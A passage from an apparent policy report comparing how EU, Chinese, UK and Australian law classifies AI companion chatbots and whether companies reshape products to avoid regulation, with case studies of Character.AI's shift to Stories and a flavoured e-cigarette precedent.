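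The reply is convincing for the screener, because a company has made a new product and described it. It is much weaker for the chat window, where nobody has written a new description. General assistants are useful because people don't need a separate product for each task, so cases like the chat window may well become more common than the wrapped screener. The duties on models mostly concern documentation and very large risks, so they don't cover such cases.

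The Commission's draft reading narrows the gap by making developers exclude high-risk uses consistently or accept responsibility for them. But the easiest way to comply is to add a clear list of forbidden uses to every document and remove the hiring examples from the website, which would help if it persuaded employers to stop using the model for hiring. Under a stronger version, developers would also have to take reasonable technical steps against the uses they forbid, much as they do under the EU's ban on nudification systems. For example, an assistant could recognise a stack of CVs and decline to rank them. This would help enforce the prohibition, but it would also frustrate people who only wanted help with their own CV.

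### Where a companion chatbot falls

Companionship is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. A company can therefore take a general assistant, give it a name and an affectionate persona, and sell it as a friend without making it high-risk. Article 25 doesn't apply, because it transfers duties only when the new purpose is high-risk. The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. Friendship doesn't obviously belong in any of them, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to add it.

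The duty that most clearly applies is in Article 50, which requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm COBALT notes that the July amendments did not postpone the Article 50 duties, which have applied since August 2, 2026, and that the Commission has published guidelines on them. The duty covers the chat app, the innkeeper, the side-panel assistant and the bear, because all four interact directly with people and there is no exclusion for games or embedded features. The studio could argue that players obviously know the innkeeper is software, but the bear's maker would struggle to argue that this is obvious to a four-year-old.

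But this is only a notice, and the Act has no equivalent of the crisis protocol that the US companion laws require. "I'd care. I'm always here for you" would therefore be lawful in all four products if the user knew it came from a machine. The EU treats the products much more evenly than California or New York does, mainly because it requires little of any of them.

The Act's bans on manipulation could apply to worse conduct, whatever the product is called. The first covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The second covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The system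 must also materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but it need not use a purposeful technique.

The second ban better fits a companion chatbot that begs a child not to log off. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to distort the child's behaviour, since the effect is enough. It would still have to show that significant harm occurred or was likely. An extra half-hour of chatting probably wouldn't qualify, but self-harm or not eating clearly would. The hard part would be showing that the chatbot's pleading, rather than the loneliness that led the child to use it, distorted her behaviour and made the harm likely.

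A companion can become high-risk if it is an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data includes faces, voices and the way a person types, but according to the draft guidelines it does not include what the person types. A text companion that infers from a user's messages that he is lonely is therefore outside the definition, while a smartwatch that infers sadness from his voice or heart rate is covered.

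| Companion | Emotion recognition under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Infers sadness from the words a user types | No |
| Infers sadness from the rhythm of the user's typing | Yes |
| Notices a raised voice and infers nothing from it | No |
| Infers anger from tone of voice and calls it an "attitude" | Yes |

The last row is a sensible rule against relabelling, but purpose still matters for current voice models. Some of them process speech directly and may respond to a trembling voice even though nobody built a separate emotion detector. A talking bear that uses such a model is an emotion recognition system if its maker advertises that it "knows when your child is sad". The same bear may not be one if the maker says nothing about this, because the definition requires that recognising emotions be the system's purpose. The Commission's view that silence can count against a provider might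 help here, but it was written for systems presented as broadly applicable, which talking bears usually are not.

The bear might also become high-risk as a toy, because EU toy safety law is among the product laws the Act refers to. Conversation isn't normally a safety component, but it might count as one in a bear that explains to a small child how to light a match, because its failure would endanger health and safety. Even then, the bear would be high-risk only if the toy needed a third-party assessment, and the duties would not begin until August 2028.

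The form of the product also affects who supervises it. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the others. The AI Office would therefore supervise a companion sold by the model's developer, while a national authority would usually supervise a startup's companion with the same model and persona.

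## China, the United Kingdom and Australia: rules by type of service

The EU has no rules specifically for companion chatbots, but China has a regulation for AI that maintains an emotional relationship with people. The UK and Australia regulate chatbots mainly through online safety law, which sorts services by type.

### China: "continuous emotional interaction"

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other departments issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services for the public that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating in "continuous emotional interaction", which includes care, companionship and support.

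This is mostly a behaviour test and doesn't depend on the device. The Measures have no exclusion for video games or for chatbots inside other software, but they do exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, scientific research and "other services that do not involve continuous emotional interaction".

The draft was much broader. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), published that December, covered any product that simulated a person and interacted emotionally with people. It did not include the word "continuous" or the list of exclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, pointed out that the draft might apply only to companions or to virtually all chatbots. The final text makes it fairly clear that the rules cover only companions, but the closing words of the exclusion leave some doubt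 about products in between.

Consider a study app for 13-year-olds. Its tutor explains fractions, but it also remembers that a girl has quarrelled with her best friend, asks her every evening how things are going, and tells her "I'm always here for you". There are two ways to read the exclusion:

1. The condition about emotional interaction applies only to the "other services". Education is then always exempt, and so is the app.
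2. The condition applies to the whole list. The app is exempt only while it has no continuous emotional interaction with the girl, so it loses the exclusion by befriending her.

The second reading is more likely to be right. The word "other" implies that the listed services also lack continuous emotional interaction, and the first reading would let a company exempt any companion by calling it a tutor. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) also gives customer service as an example of a field where anthropomorphic services operate, though that may just be loose wording. The one point in favour of the first reading is that the second makes the exclusion redundant, since a service without continuous emotional interaction doesn't meet the core definition anyway. But regulators often list examples just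 to reassure companies.

On the second reading, the company needs a parent's consent for the 13-year-old, because the Measures require it for users under 14. It also has to provide a special mode for minors and submit a security assessment to the provincial authorities. A company has to submit the assessment whether it launches a new product or adds emotional functions to an existing one, so putting a companion inside a study app doesn't avoid the requirement.

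The Measures don't define "continuous", so it is hard to say how much friendliness brings a service under them. A tutor that says "don't give up" every day offers some support, but few people would call that an emotional relationship. Memory between sessions would probably count as evidence of continuity, but a companion that talks to someone for three hours each evening might qualify even if it forgets everything overnight. In the social science journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the definition needs improvement and propose combining a general definition with a list of examples.

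董 and 汪 also want separate duties for companies that offer these services directly and companies that supply them indirectly. This distinction would matter to a developer whose model runs inside someone else's study app.

The Measures are strictest about minors. Operators may not offer minors "virtual intimate relationships", such as virtual relatives or partners, even with a parent's consent. The app is probably illegal for the girl if the tutor presents itself as her big sister, but it may need only a parent's consent if the tutor presents itself as a friend. Because the rule says "such as", a regulator could treat a very close friendship as an intimate relationship too. Otherwise, the company could comply by changing the tutor's persona and leaving the conversations much the same.

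According to Geopolitechs, the final text added this ban but dropped some of the draft's other rules, including a ban on virtual relatives for elderly users and a requirement that a human take over in extreme cases. It also added small fines of up to 100,000 yuan in serious cases, or 200,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. The power to stop a service or suspend new registrations probably matters more to a large company.

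An exempt product is still subject to other Chinese rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists separate regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, each for a different form of AI application. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) also lists a draft regulation on virtual humans and a set of standards for humanoid robots. A company that turns its chatbot into an avatar or a robot may therefore face more rules.

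### Which chatbots the UK's Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that let people post and share content (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026), as well as search services. It therefore covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the UK's digital and culture department. It does not cover a stand-alone chatbot that only generates its own replies and doesn't let users share them.

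Neither web search nor sharing has much to do with the risk a chatbot poses to a lonely teenager. The Act covers a homework helper that looks up facts online, but it may not cover a companion that talks to the teenager all night. An operator could take some chatbots outside the Act by removing both functions. This would badly damage a general assistant, which needs current information, but would do much less harm to a virtual girlfriend. The Act is therefore easiest to escape for the products that depend most on emotional attachment.

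The Act can treat the same model differently in two products. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok had created. DCMS says the Act's scope prevented Ofcom from investigating the stand-alone Grok service in the same way.

The gap affects fewer users than it might seem to. The Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most, according to the government's July 2026 response to its consultation on children's online safety. But the Act regulates content. Covered services must deal with illegal material and protect children from harmful material, such as instructions for eating disorders. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) objects that this ignores how companies design chatbots to make users believe the chatbots care. The reply in the running example, "I'd care. I'm always here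 for you", is neither illegal nor obviously harmful, so even a covered operator would probably have no duty under the Act to change it.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which also created the nudification offence, gave the government a power to close the gap. On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation on how to use that power. The consultation runs until January 26, 2027, and covers image, video and audio generators and AI agents as well as chatbots. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

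These proposals concern illegal content. The provider of a stand-alone companion covered by them would have to assess the risk of it encouraging suicide, for example, but wouldn't necessarily have the Act's wider duties to protect children.

### The UK plan for "romantic companions"

A separate UK government plan deals with sexual chatbots. *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, a press release of June 15, 2026, said that "romantic companion" chatbots, which it described as designed to simulate sexual relationships or role play, would have to enforce a minimum age of 18. It also said that "similar intimate functionalities" would be restricted for under-18s on other chatbots.

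The details are in DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement from the science and technology department. The age limit would apply to chatbots "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships". Children could still use general-purpose chatbots, but users would have to prove that they were adults before using sexually explicit features. The government described those features in three ways, which could lead to quite different rules:

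| Wording | Would it cover a general assistant that users can talk into explicit role play? |
|---|---|
| "similar intimate functionalities" | Unclear |
| features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction" | Probably not |
| features "that enable sexually explicit interaction" | Probably, unless its safeguards prevent this |

*Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's objection that, under the second wording, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might fall outside the rule because nobody specifically designed them for sexual conversation, even if people use them as companions. The objection is sound for that wording, which depends on what a service was designed to do. It is weaker against the third wording, under which the ordinary chat window could count as a feature that enables explicit conversation. Those drafting the regulations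 will have to choose between the two wordings.

McStay, a professor at Bangor University, has a deeper objection, which is that sex was never the main harm. His survey of British teenagers found that they mostly use ChatGPT as their companion and seldom for romance. A chatbot can tell a teenager that "no one else will understand" without saying anything sexual. But he admits that a broader rule on companionship or emotional support would be very hard to write, and that a well-funded developer could easily argue that its product fell just outside it.

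He suggests regulating "emulated empathy", meaning technology built to look as though it cares. He led the group that wrote a standard on this for IEEE, an engineering association, with 29 recommendations such as detecting early signs of dependency. An advantage of his idea is that it applies to a design property instead of a type of app. But using it to decide which products to cover would bring in nearly every assistant that sounds warm, which is much the same problem as with California's capability test.

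The government went somewhat beyond sexual content in July. The second part of DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) said that chatbots would have to introduce regular breaks for under-18s, partly because children may become attached to them. Experts will advise on the length and frequency of the breaks. The rule doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is romantic or even a companion.

It does exempt chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings". The word "typically" suggests that ordinary use matters, so the furniture shop's bot would stay exempt even if one customer talked to it about her dead husband. But people typically use general assistants at work too, so the breaks won't have much effect unless the regulations deny those assistants the exemption.

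The trade association techUK wanted a much larger exemption. In May, its *Children Online* asked the government to limit new AI duties to companion services and "expressly exclude embedded AI features in non-companion products", an exclusion similar to Colorado's. The July response didn't adopt the proposal but left the detailed definitions to later regulations, so techUK may still get part of what it asked for.

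None of these plans for under-18s is in force yet. Keir Starmer's government, which announced them, has since left office, according to a label on DSIT's consultation page. The first regulations will cover the social media ban for under-16s, which that government expected to begin in spring 2027. It promised the other regulations within a year of the July response. Chatbots are already widely used. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found in November that both children and adults were using them for companionship.

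### Australia: six codes for different services

Australia has binding rules for both companion and general chatbots. Industry groups drafted six codes, which the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered in 2025. They took effect in March 2026. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* lists the services the codes cover, including app stores, gaming services, pornography websites, generative AI services, AI companion chatbots and equipment suppliers.

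A general chatbot is a generative AI service, so its operator can't avoid the codes simply by denying that it is a companion. Renaming a product is therefore less useful than it is in many US states. But the codes still set different duties for different types of service.

The duties mostly concern material unsuitable for children, such as pornography, high-impact violence and content about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A companion chatbot that tells a child it loves her doesn't produce any of these. But eSafety says the codes and standards also require companion services to provide crisis and mental health information, which appears to go further than the UK's Act.

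A company's own terms can also affect which rules apply to it. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains that social media services that allow pornography or self-harm material must check that users are adults before showing it to them. Nothing changes for a service whose terms forbid pornography, such as Facebook. This is reasonable if the service enforces its terms, but a chatbot inside a social network could produce forbidden material without anyone having posted it. eSafety says it will take enforcement action over systemic failures, so a single bad reply probably wouldn't lead to action.

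In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to four companies offering companion services, asking how they protected children. A company that didn't answer could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. One of them, Character.AI, reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia.

Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s. Another of the companies, Chub AI, withdrew its service from Australia. eSafety regards these changes as positive, and the notices may well have contributed to them. The changes are weaker evidence of the codes' effect, since Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States.

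About two months after the codes began, eSafety (2026) formally directed a nudification service to comply with them. Ignoring such a direction can lead to a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. This service and the four companion companies are all specialists, so we can infer little from these actions about how the Commissioner would treat a general assistant that a child had come to confide in. That situation is common enough to matter, since eSafety found that 20% of children who had ever used an AI companion or assistant used one at least daily.

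### The four products in three countries

The table applies these rules to the running example, in which each product remembers the user and gives the same comforting reply. As before, the answers are interpretations. The table omits the UK's planned rule on sexual features because nothing in the reply is sexual.

| Product | China's Interim Measures | UK Online Safety Act now | UK breaks for under-18s (planned) | Australia's codes |
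|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chat app | Unclear | Yes, if it searches the web or lets users share content | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Game innkeeper | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| (c) Side-panel assistant | Probably not | Yes, if it searches the web | Unclear | Probably |
| (d) Talking toy | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |

In China, the chat app is the hardest to classify. It is partly a question-answering service, which the Measures exclude, but a user who confides in it every night may be having a continuous emotional interaction. The side-panel assistant is less likely to develop that kind of relationship with a user. The innkeeper has a personality and a memory, and the Measures do not exclude games.

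Whether the UK Act covers the innkeeper depends on the rest of the game. If players can send each other messages, the game is already a service for sharing content, but it is less clear that the Act covers what the innkeeper says privately to one player. The bear doesn't search the web or share anything, so the Act probably doesn't cover it.

Where the rules apply, their requirements for the reply also differ. China's Measures require an operator that notices extreme emotions to comfort the user and encourage them to seek help. "I'd care" offers comfort but doesn't encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly says they intend to kill themselves, the operator must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. In Australia, the reply's lack of crisis information could be a problem for any of the products that counts as a companion.

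China is also more permissive than New York or California about the talking bear itself. Its Measures encourage companies to develop suitable AI care for children, so a four-year-old may have a talking bear with a memory if her parents consent. The bear can probably act as her friend, but it is not allowed to play the role of her grandmother.

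## Is it happening? Evidence that products are shaped to avoid the rules

Companies have a reason to consider the law when choosing a product's form, because the same talking bear can carry heavy legal duties in one form and almost none in another. Showing that they do this is much harder. A company that sells a "wellness coach" may be avoiding the rules on therapy, or it may have chosen that product for other reasons.

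### What counts as regulatory arbitrage

The term "regulatory arbitrage" comes from finance and tax. Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, describes people who exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". They restructure the deal to lower its regulatory costs while keeping its economics much the same. Pollman, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), defines the term more broadly as structuring any activity to take advantage of gaps or differences between laws. One of her examples is shadow banking, in which firms outside banking regulation do much of what banks do.

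With an AI product, the closest thing to the economics of a deal is what the product does for its user, including the risk that worried the legislature. Arbitrage then requires that the new form lawfully carries lighter duties, that the company chose it at least partly for that reason, and that the product still does much the same thing. This separates it from three other kinds of conduct:

- **Evasion.** The law still covers the product, and the company ignores or hides this. A shop that sells a banned talking bear as a "decorative cushion" is breaking the law.
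- **Ordinary use of an exemption.** The company would have chosen the same form anyway. A furniture shop runs a returns bot because customers return furniture.
- **Redesign that removes the risk.** The product no longer does what worried the legislature. The law has then arguably worked, even if the company only wanted to escape it.

Some cases are partly redesign and partly arbitrage. Instructing the New York bear never to bring up feelings first changes its behavior, but it still answers a sad child as it did before.

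Motive is the hardest element to prove, because most of the evidence is inside the company. The product's behavior affects a child the same way whatever the motive, and it is easier to check, since anyone can send the same messages to both versions and compare the replies.

Pollman also asks why arbitrage isn't more common. She cites Fleischer's list of restraints, which includes the law itself, the cost of arranging the deal, professional and ethical norms, and politics. An AI product often costs little to rearrange, because an operator can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in an afternoon. Political pressure is probably a stronger restraint here than in tax planning, because far more people have read about teenagers who died after confiding in chatbots than follow corporate tax structures.

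### Flavoured e-cigarettes: a precedent with figures

In 2020, US regulators restricted one type of flavoured e-cigarette and left another mostly alone. Surveys of young people recorded what happened next.

In 2019, 27.5% of American high school students currently used e-cigarettes, according to *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students*. They most often used devices with prefilled cartridges or pods. In January 2020 the FDA announced that, among products sold without its authorisation, it would prioritise enforcement against:

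- flavoured products that used cartridges, except those with tobacco or menthol flavour;
- any product whose maker failed to take adequate measures to keep it from minors;
- any product that targeted minors or whose marketing was likely to encourage them to use it.

Only the first of these depended on the type of device. A mango-flavoured disposable e-cigarette therefore fell outside it, though its maker could still become a priority because of its own conduct. *Characteristics associated with device type* explains that the agency left disposables out because few young people used them. The agency also wanted to leave some flavoured products for adults who were trying to give up cigarettes, according to a statement quoted by The Hospitalist.

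The policy took effect on February 6, 2020. The table combines figures from that first report with two others, *Characteristics of e-Cigarette Use Behaviors Among US Youth, 2020* and *Disposable e-cigarette use and associated factors*.

| Measure | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| High school students who used e-cigarettes | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Share of those users who used disposables | 2.4% | 26.5% |
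| Share of middle school users who used disposables | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| All high school students who used disposables | 0.7% | 5.1% |

Disposables became much more popular, but total use still fell. If the survey counted each student under one main device, use of all other devices fell 12.4 percentage points, from about 26.8% of high school students to 14.4%, while use of disposables rose 4.4 points. Even if every additional disposable user had switched from another device, switching would account for only a little over a third of the drop in other devices.

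These figures are weaker evidence about the policy than they look. The 2020 survey ran from January 16 to March 16, according to CDC's *Youth e-cigarette use is down, but 3.6 million still use e-cigarettes*, so it began three weeks before enforcement did. Some of the move to disposables may well have happened before enforcement began. The fall in total use also has other possible causes, including a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, a public education campaign and an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping.

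*Health Risks Associated with Adopting New-Generation Disposable Products Among Young Adults* provides better evidence because it followed the same young people over time. It found that a large proportion of those who used cartridges in 2019 had switched to disposables by 2021. The annual surveys had only compared different groups of students, so researchers had to infer that individuals were switching.

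The FDA responded fairly quickly, sending warning letters in July 2020 that told several disposable e-cigarette brands to withdraw products that appealed to young people, according to *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands*. The agency could do this under its existing powers because the exemption only set enforcement priorities and had never made unauthorised disposables legal. A chatbot exclusion is harder to correct because it removes the duty itself, so the legislature may have to amend the statute.

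The warning letters did not reverse the shift to disposables. In the six months to mid-June 2024, disposables made up 92.8% of the 6,287 e-cigarette products sold in the United States. Falling prices, larger devices and stronger nicotine had also helped disposables grow, so the 2020 exemption can't explain all of the shift.

The FDA exempted disposables because few young people used them in 2019, but that did not reliably predict what young people would use once the alternative became harder to get. A legislature that exempts game characters because few teenagers confide in them today could make the same mistake.

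The comparison is limited because these figures show that users moved, not that any manufacturer designed a product to escape the policy. The FDA was also trying to take flavoured cartridges off the market, while the first chatbot laws mostly required notices and crisis referrals, so chatbot companies had far less reason to look for an alternative. A teenager who misses a particular character also may not accept a different chatbot as easily as a nicotine user accepts a different device.

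### What would count as evidence for AI products

The kinds of evidence below run from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Found by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in a law's text | Arbitrage is possible | Many gaps, in several countries |
| A request for the gap | Someone in the industry values it | A public request in the UK; mostly indirect signs in US states |
| A product in an exempt or lightly regulated form that behaves like a regulated one | The legal category is a poor guide to the risk | General assistants that teenagers use as companions; toys that call themselves friends |
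| A product that changed after a rule | The rule may have influenced the company | Relabelled therapy apps; Character.AI's changes for minors, though these have other likely causes |
| A finding by a court or regulator | The facts, and possibly the motive | Apparently none on arbitrage between chatbot categories |

Even many gaps in the rules don't show that anyone uses them. A trade group's request for an exclusion is only slightly better evidence, since the group might want to spare its members paperwork on products that were never risky. When a product changes after a rule is introduced, it is hard to tell what the company would have done without the rule. Internal documents could settle that, but they usually become public only through a lawsuit.

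The relabelled therapy apps are probably the closest match so far to products shaped to avoid the rules. There is no sign that Earkick's chatbot changed much when the company relabelled it, but the chief executive hasn't publicly given the new state laws as the reason.

App store listings would be a good place to look for more cases, because an operator that wanted to leave the companion category might call its app a game or a journal. No published audit seems to track the categories and age ratings of companion apps as the new laws take effect. The closest evidence is the mismatch between the descriptions and age settings of AI toys on Amazon.

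Auditors would need to record each app's category, age rating and description before January 1, 2027, when several of the laws take effect, and again some months later. They would also need to send each app the same messages both times. If a "virtual girlfriend" became a "role-playing game" but answered a lonely user the same way, that would be fairly strong evidence of arbitrage. A new category alone would be weak evidence, because the app might have become a real game. Auditors can sometimes find old listings in web archives, but they can't test how an app used to reply, so they have little time left to collect the first set of replies.

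### Character.AI's move from chat to stories

Character.AI changed its product for minors more than any other large companion company, and it did so while lawmakers were writing the new rules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sewell Setzer's family sues; the company limits sexual conversations with minors the same day |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 |
| October 28, 2025 | Senators announce the GUARD Act |
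| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Late November 2025 | The ban begins, and the company launches Stories |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues; the company settles with several families |
| October 12, 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy |
| December 2, 2026 | The company announces a buyer for the platform |

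In Stories, a user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, and makes choices that steer the plot. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes a test of one ready-made story. The story moved through fixed points, and at each, the reviewer had to choose one of three actions. He couldn't talk freely to the characters and compared the experience to a Choose Your Own Adventure book.

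In that form, Stories probably falls outside California's and New York's definitions, because the characters can't hold much of a conversation with someone who only presses one of three buttons. But this limit also removes most of the risk those laws address. A teenager can't tell a character "I don't think anyone would care if I wasn't here anymore" or make it her confidant. Stories therefore looks more like a real redesign than arbitrage.

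The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) disputes how much safer the new arrangement is. It alleges that Stories lets minors set up scenes of violence and of explicit and romantic relationships, and that children can easily get back to open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate. If the first allegation is true, the content may still harm teenagers, though this is a different problem from emotional dependence. If the second is true, those children are using the ordinary companion product because the age check failed, which has nothing to do with product categories.

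The company's reasons are harder to establish. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, also mentions several lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry.

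California's SB 243 alone is a poor explanation for Character.AI's decision to close its chat to minors. The law lets operators offer companion chatbots to minors if they provide certain notices and safeguards, so the company could have complied without closing its chat to roughly 10% of its 20 million users. The GUARD Act would have required a ban on minors, but senators announced it only a day before Character.AI announced its change. The company might have known the bill was coming, but it probably didn't plan the whole change around it.

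Lawsuits explain the timing somewhat better. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company's earlier limits on sexual conversations came on the day Setzer's family sued. But the lawsuits, the inquiry and the bills all followed from much the same deaths and injuries, so it may be impossible to tell how much each contributed.

It is also unclear where the teenagers went. In December 2026, a year after the ban, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company held account information for about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Many of these minors may have stayed for Stories, or they may have left without deleting their accounts. If they moved to a general assistant or a less careful companion app, the ban may have shifted the risk to another product, as happened with some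 young e-cigarette users. No equivalent survey exists to check this.

TechRadar's reviewer wanted something between free chat and three fixed choices, and the company had promised more formats. A game that let teenagers type replies to the characters would be much closer to arbitrage, because it would bring back most of what the company had removed.

### The bankruptcy and sale

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed its bankruptcy on "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Harrison Dupré, the bankruptcy documents showed large legal fees and a platform that cost more to run than it earned. The bankruptcy therefore does not prove that companion laws drive companies out of business. Only three of the twelve state laws were in force by then, and those three had modest requirements.

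The sale shows how easily a voluntary redesign can be undone. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them. By the end of November, 42 were opposing the sale of users' data, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

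The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered more than $32 million for the Character.ai platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will keep the platform running, is committed to the existing safety standards, and will not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users. None of this prevents the buyer from admitting new teenage users later or changing what they can do.

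The sale needs the court's approval, and the company expects to complete it around December 31. New York's second statute and the laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, so the new owner will have more to gain from an exempt product than Character.AI had in 2025. If the new owner brought back conversations for minors in a product it called a game, that would be much clearer evidence that companies use the exclusions.

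### Teenagers who already use ChatGPT as a companion

People can use a general assistant as a companion without any change to the product. In November 2025, McStay and Vian Bakir of Bangor University surveyed 1,009 British users of AI companions, aged 13 to 18. McStay reports that 78% of them named ChatGPT as a tool they used. The researchers found these users by screening 1,279 teenagers, about 79% of whom had used an AI companion.

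The survey counted what teenagers did with a product rather than how its maker described it. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) says that 96% of respondents had used at least one of 31 listed applications as a companion. It gives these other results:

- 52% had confided something important or serious to an AI companion at least once;
- 53% had moderate to complete trust in its information and advice, while 13% had moderate or complete distrust;
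- 32% found conversations with it more satisfying than those with friends, while 44% found them less satisfying;
- 7% thought it was replacing some of their friendships, while 67% saw no effect on them.

Since 78% of the teenagers used ChatGPT and 52% had confided in some AI companion, at least 30% must have done both, which is about 300 teenagers in this sample. The published figures don't show how many confided in ChatGPT itself. Some of those who did both may have used ChatGPT for advice about clothes and told their secrets to another chatbot.

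"Companion" also has a broad meaning here. The most common reason for using one was to get advice, and only about 5% mentioned romance or sex. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to apologise to a friend may count as a companion user without having anything like a relationship with it. The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence that most teenagers have an AI friend, though the finding that 52% had confided something serious is harder to dismiss.

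The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) also found that people in the UK increasingly turn to AI tools for personal support, emotional advice and companionship. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, ABC News noted in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) that teenagers already used the chatbot for companionship as well as schoolwork.

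None of this is evidence of arbitrage, because the UK had no companion law to avoid when the Bangor survey took place and OpenAI had sold ChatGPT as a general assistant from the start. But it does make arbitrage a smaller part of the problem. If many of the conversations that worry legislators already take place in general assistants, a law limited to products sold as companions won't cover them, even if every company acts in good faith. Such a law could also push more teenagers towards general assistants by making dedicated companions harder to use.

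### Enforcement under the companion laws

No court or regulator appears to have applied California's SB 243 or New York's 2025 law to a disputed product in a public case yet, though a private suit could easily have attracted little attention. SB 243 has no civil penalties, as the Daily Journal notes, so enforcement depends largely on lawsuits by people injured by a violation. Someone who was never referred to a crisis line may not know that the law required a referral.

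The major cases so far rely on laws other than companion laws. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), and Kentucky isn't one of the twelve states with a companion law. The eight states that sued OpenAI relied on consumer protection law, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). Claims like these don't usually depend on whether a chatbot is a companion, so calling it something else offers little protection against them, which reduces the benefit of repackaging. For the same reason, courts may never have to decide in these suits where the companion category ends.

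A California law will provide some evidence in 2027. From July 1, companion chatbot operators must report each year on how they handle suicidal users and how many times they referred someone to a crisis service, and they must publish these figures on their websites. An operator that thinks it is exempt will presumably publish nothing, so researchers could compare the operators that report with the apps that people use as companions. A missing report might mean that the operator is exempt or that it is ignoring the law.

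### How much the missing evidence matters

Nine of the twelve companion laws do not take effect until 2027, so companies have had little to avoid. Few would rebuild a product to escape the modest duties in the first laws, and companies preparing for the later ones may not have released their redesigned products yet.

The current lack of clear public evidence is only weak evidence that arbitrage will stay rare, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think arbitrage is equally likely to become common or stay rare. Suppose also that there would be a 20% chance of clear public evidence by now if it were going to become common, and no chance otherwise. Finding no such evidence would lower your estimate that it will become common from 50% to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. If the laws had been in force for five years and the chance of evidence by now were 90%, finding none would lower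 it to about 9%.

The changes companies have already made have other plausible causes. Bloomberg Government reports that some companies have begun to change their policies to prepare for investigations. Others may want to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, save money, or keep users who prefer a different product. A rule in one country can also lead a company to change its product everywhere, which makes it harder to link the change to any particular law.

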